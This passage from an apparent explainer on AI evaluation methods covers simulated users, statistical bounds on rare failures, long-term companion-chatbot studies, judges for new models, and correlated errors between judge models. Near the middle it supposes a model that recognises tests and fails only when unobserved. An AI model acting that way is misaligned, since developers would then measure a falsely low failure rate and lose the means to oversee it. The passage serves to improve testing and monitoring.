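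Simulated users can stand in for real ones, but the results are less accurate. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated results differed from results with real people by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A prediction based on simulated users would therefore be less reliable for the second group.

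### Failures too rare to see

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, which is approximately:

p = 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, that would mean about 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

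The trials must also be independent. If a developer runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs contain only 50 separate pieces of evidence. The limit is then nearly 6% instead of 0.3%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the limit for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

Short tests can miss harm that builds up over time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 30 days of conversation between companion chatbots and young users. Across six models, the chatbot's average safety score was still at or above its first-day level for between 37.5% and 55.6% of simulated users.

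The method may explain part of that decline. Scores could not exceed 4, so a chatbot that began with a 4 would fall below its starting point after one imperfect day. The study also used simulated users and did not measure any child's actual development. It is a reason to run longer tests, but it does not measure how often harm occurs.

### New models and familiar tests

Developers often replace a model before anyone has collected data on its outcomes. When METR published its study of merge decisions in March 2026, the newest of the five models was more than five months old, and METR warned that later models might do better. Records from the old model remain useful for testing a judge or monitor, but a new model may make kinds of mistakes that the judge has never graded.

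A developer can check this quickly with a fresh sample. If experts grade 300 of the new model's outputs and the judge agrees with them on 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop from the judge's earlier performance. This check doesn't replace the missing outcomes, because the experts' grades are still opinions.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Simulated customers, for example, can give a test away because they ask more questions and are more polite than real ones. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and never fails those, but fails 2% of the time otherwise. The developer would measure a failure rate of 1%, but the rate in use would be 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise without correcting it. Tests built from real conversations contain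 fewer clues, and a random sample of the model's actual work contains none that the tester has added.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models from the same developer may share training data and methods, and therefore errors. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers out of 1,000, and a judge model with unrelated weaknesses would catch 80 of them. A judge from the same family shares the misconception behind 60 of the errors, so it misses those and catches 80% of the other 40. It finds only 32 errors, and the developer reports an error rate of 3.2% instead of 10%.

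A second judge from that family would probably miss the same 60 answers, so close agreement between the two would be weak evidence that their scores are right. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends using judges from at least two providers and reporting how closely they agree across providers. This should help, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from the same public text.

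The most useful outputs for experts to check are therefore the ones that every model accepted. In the example, the judge from the same family passes 968 answers, 68 of which are wrong. A random sample of 100 of the passed answers would contain about seven errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 0.1%.
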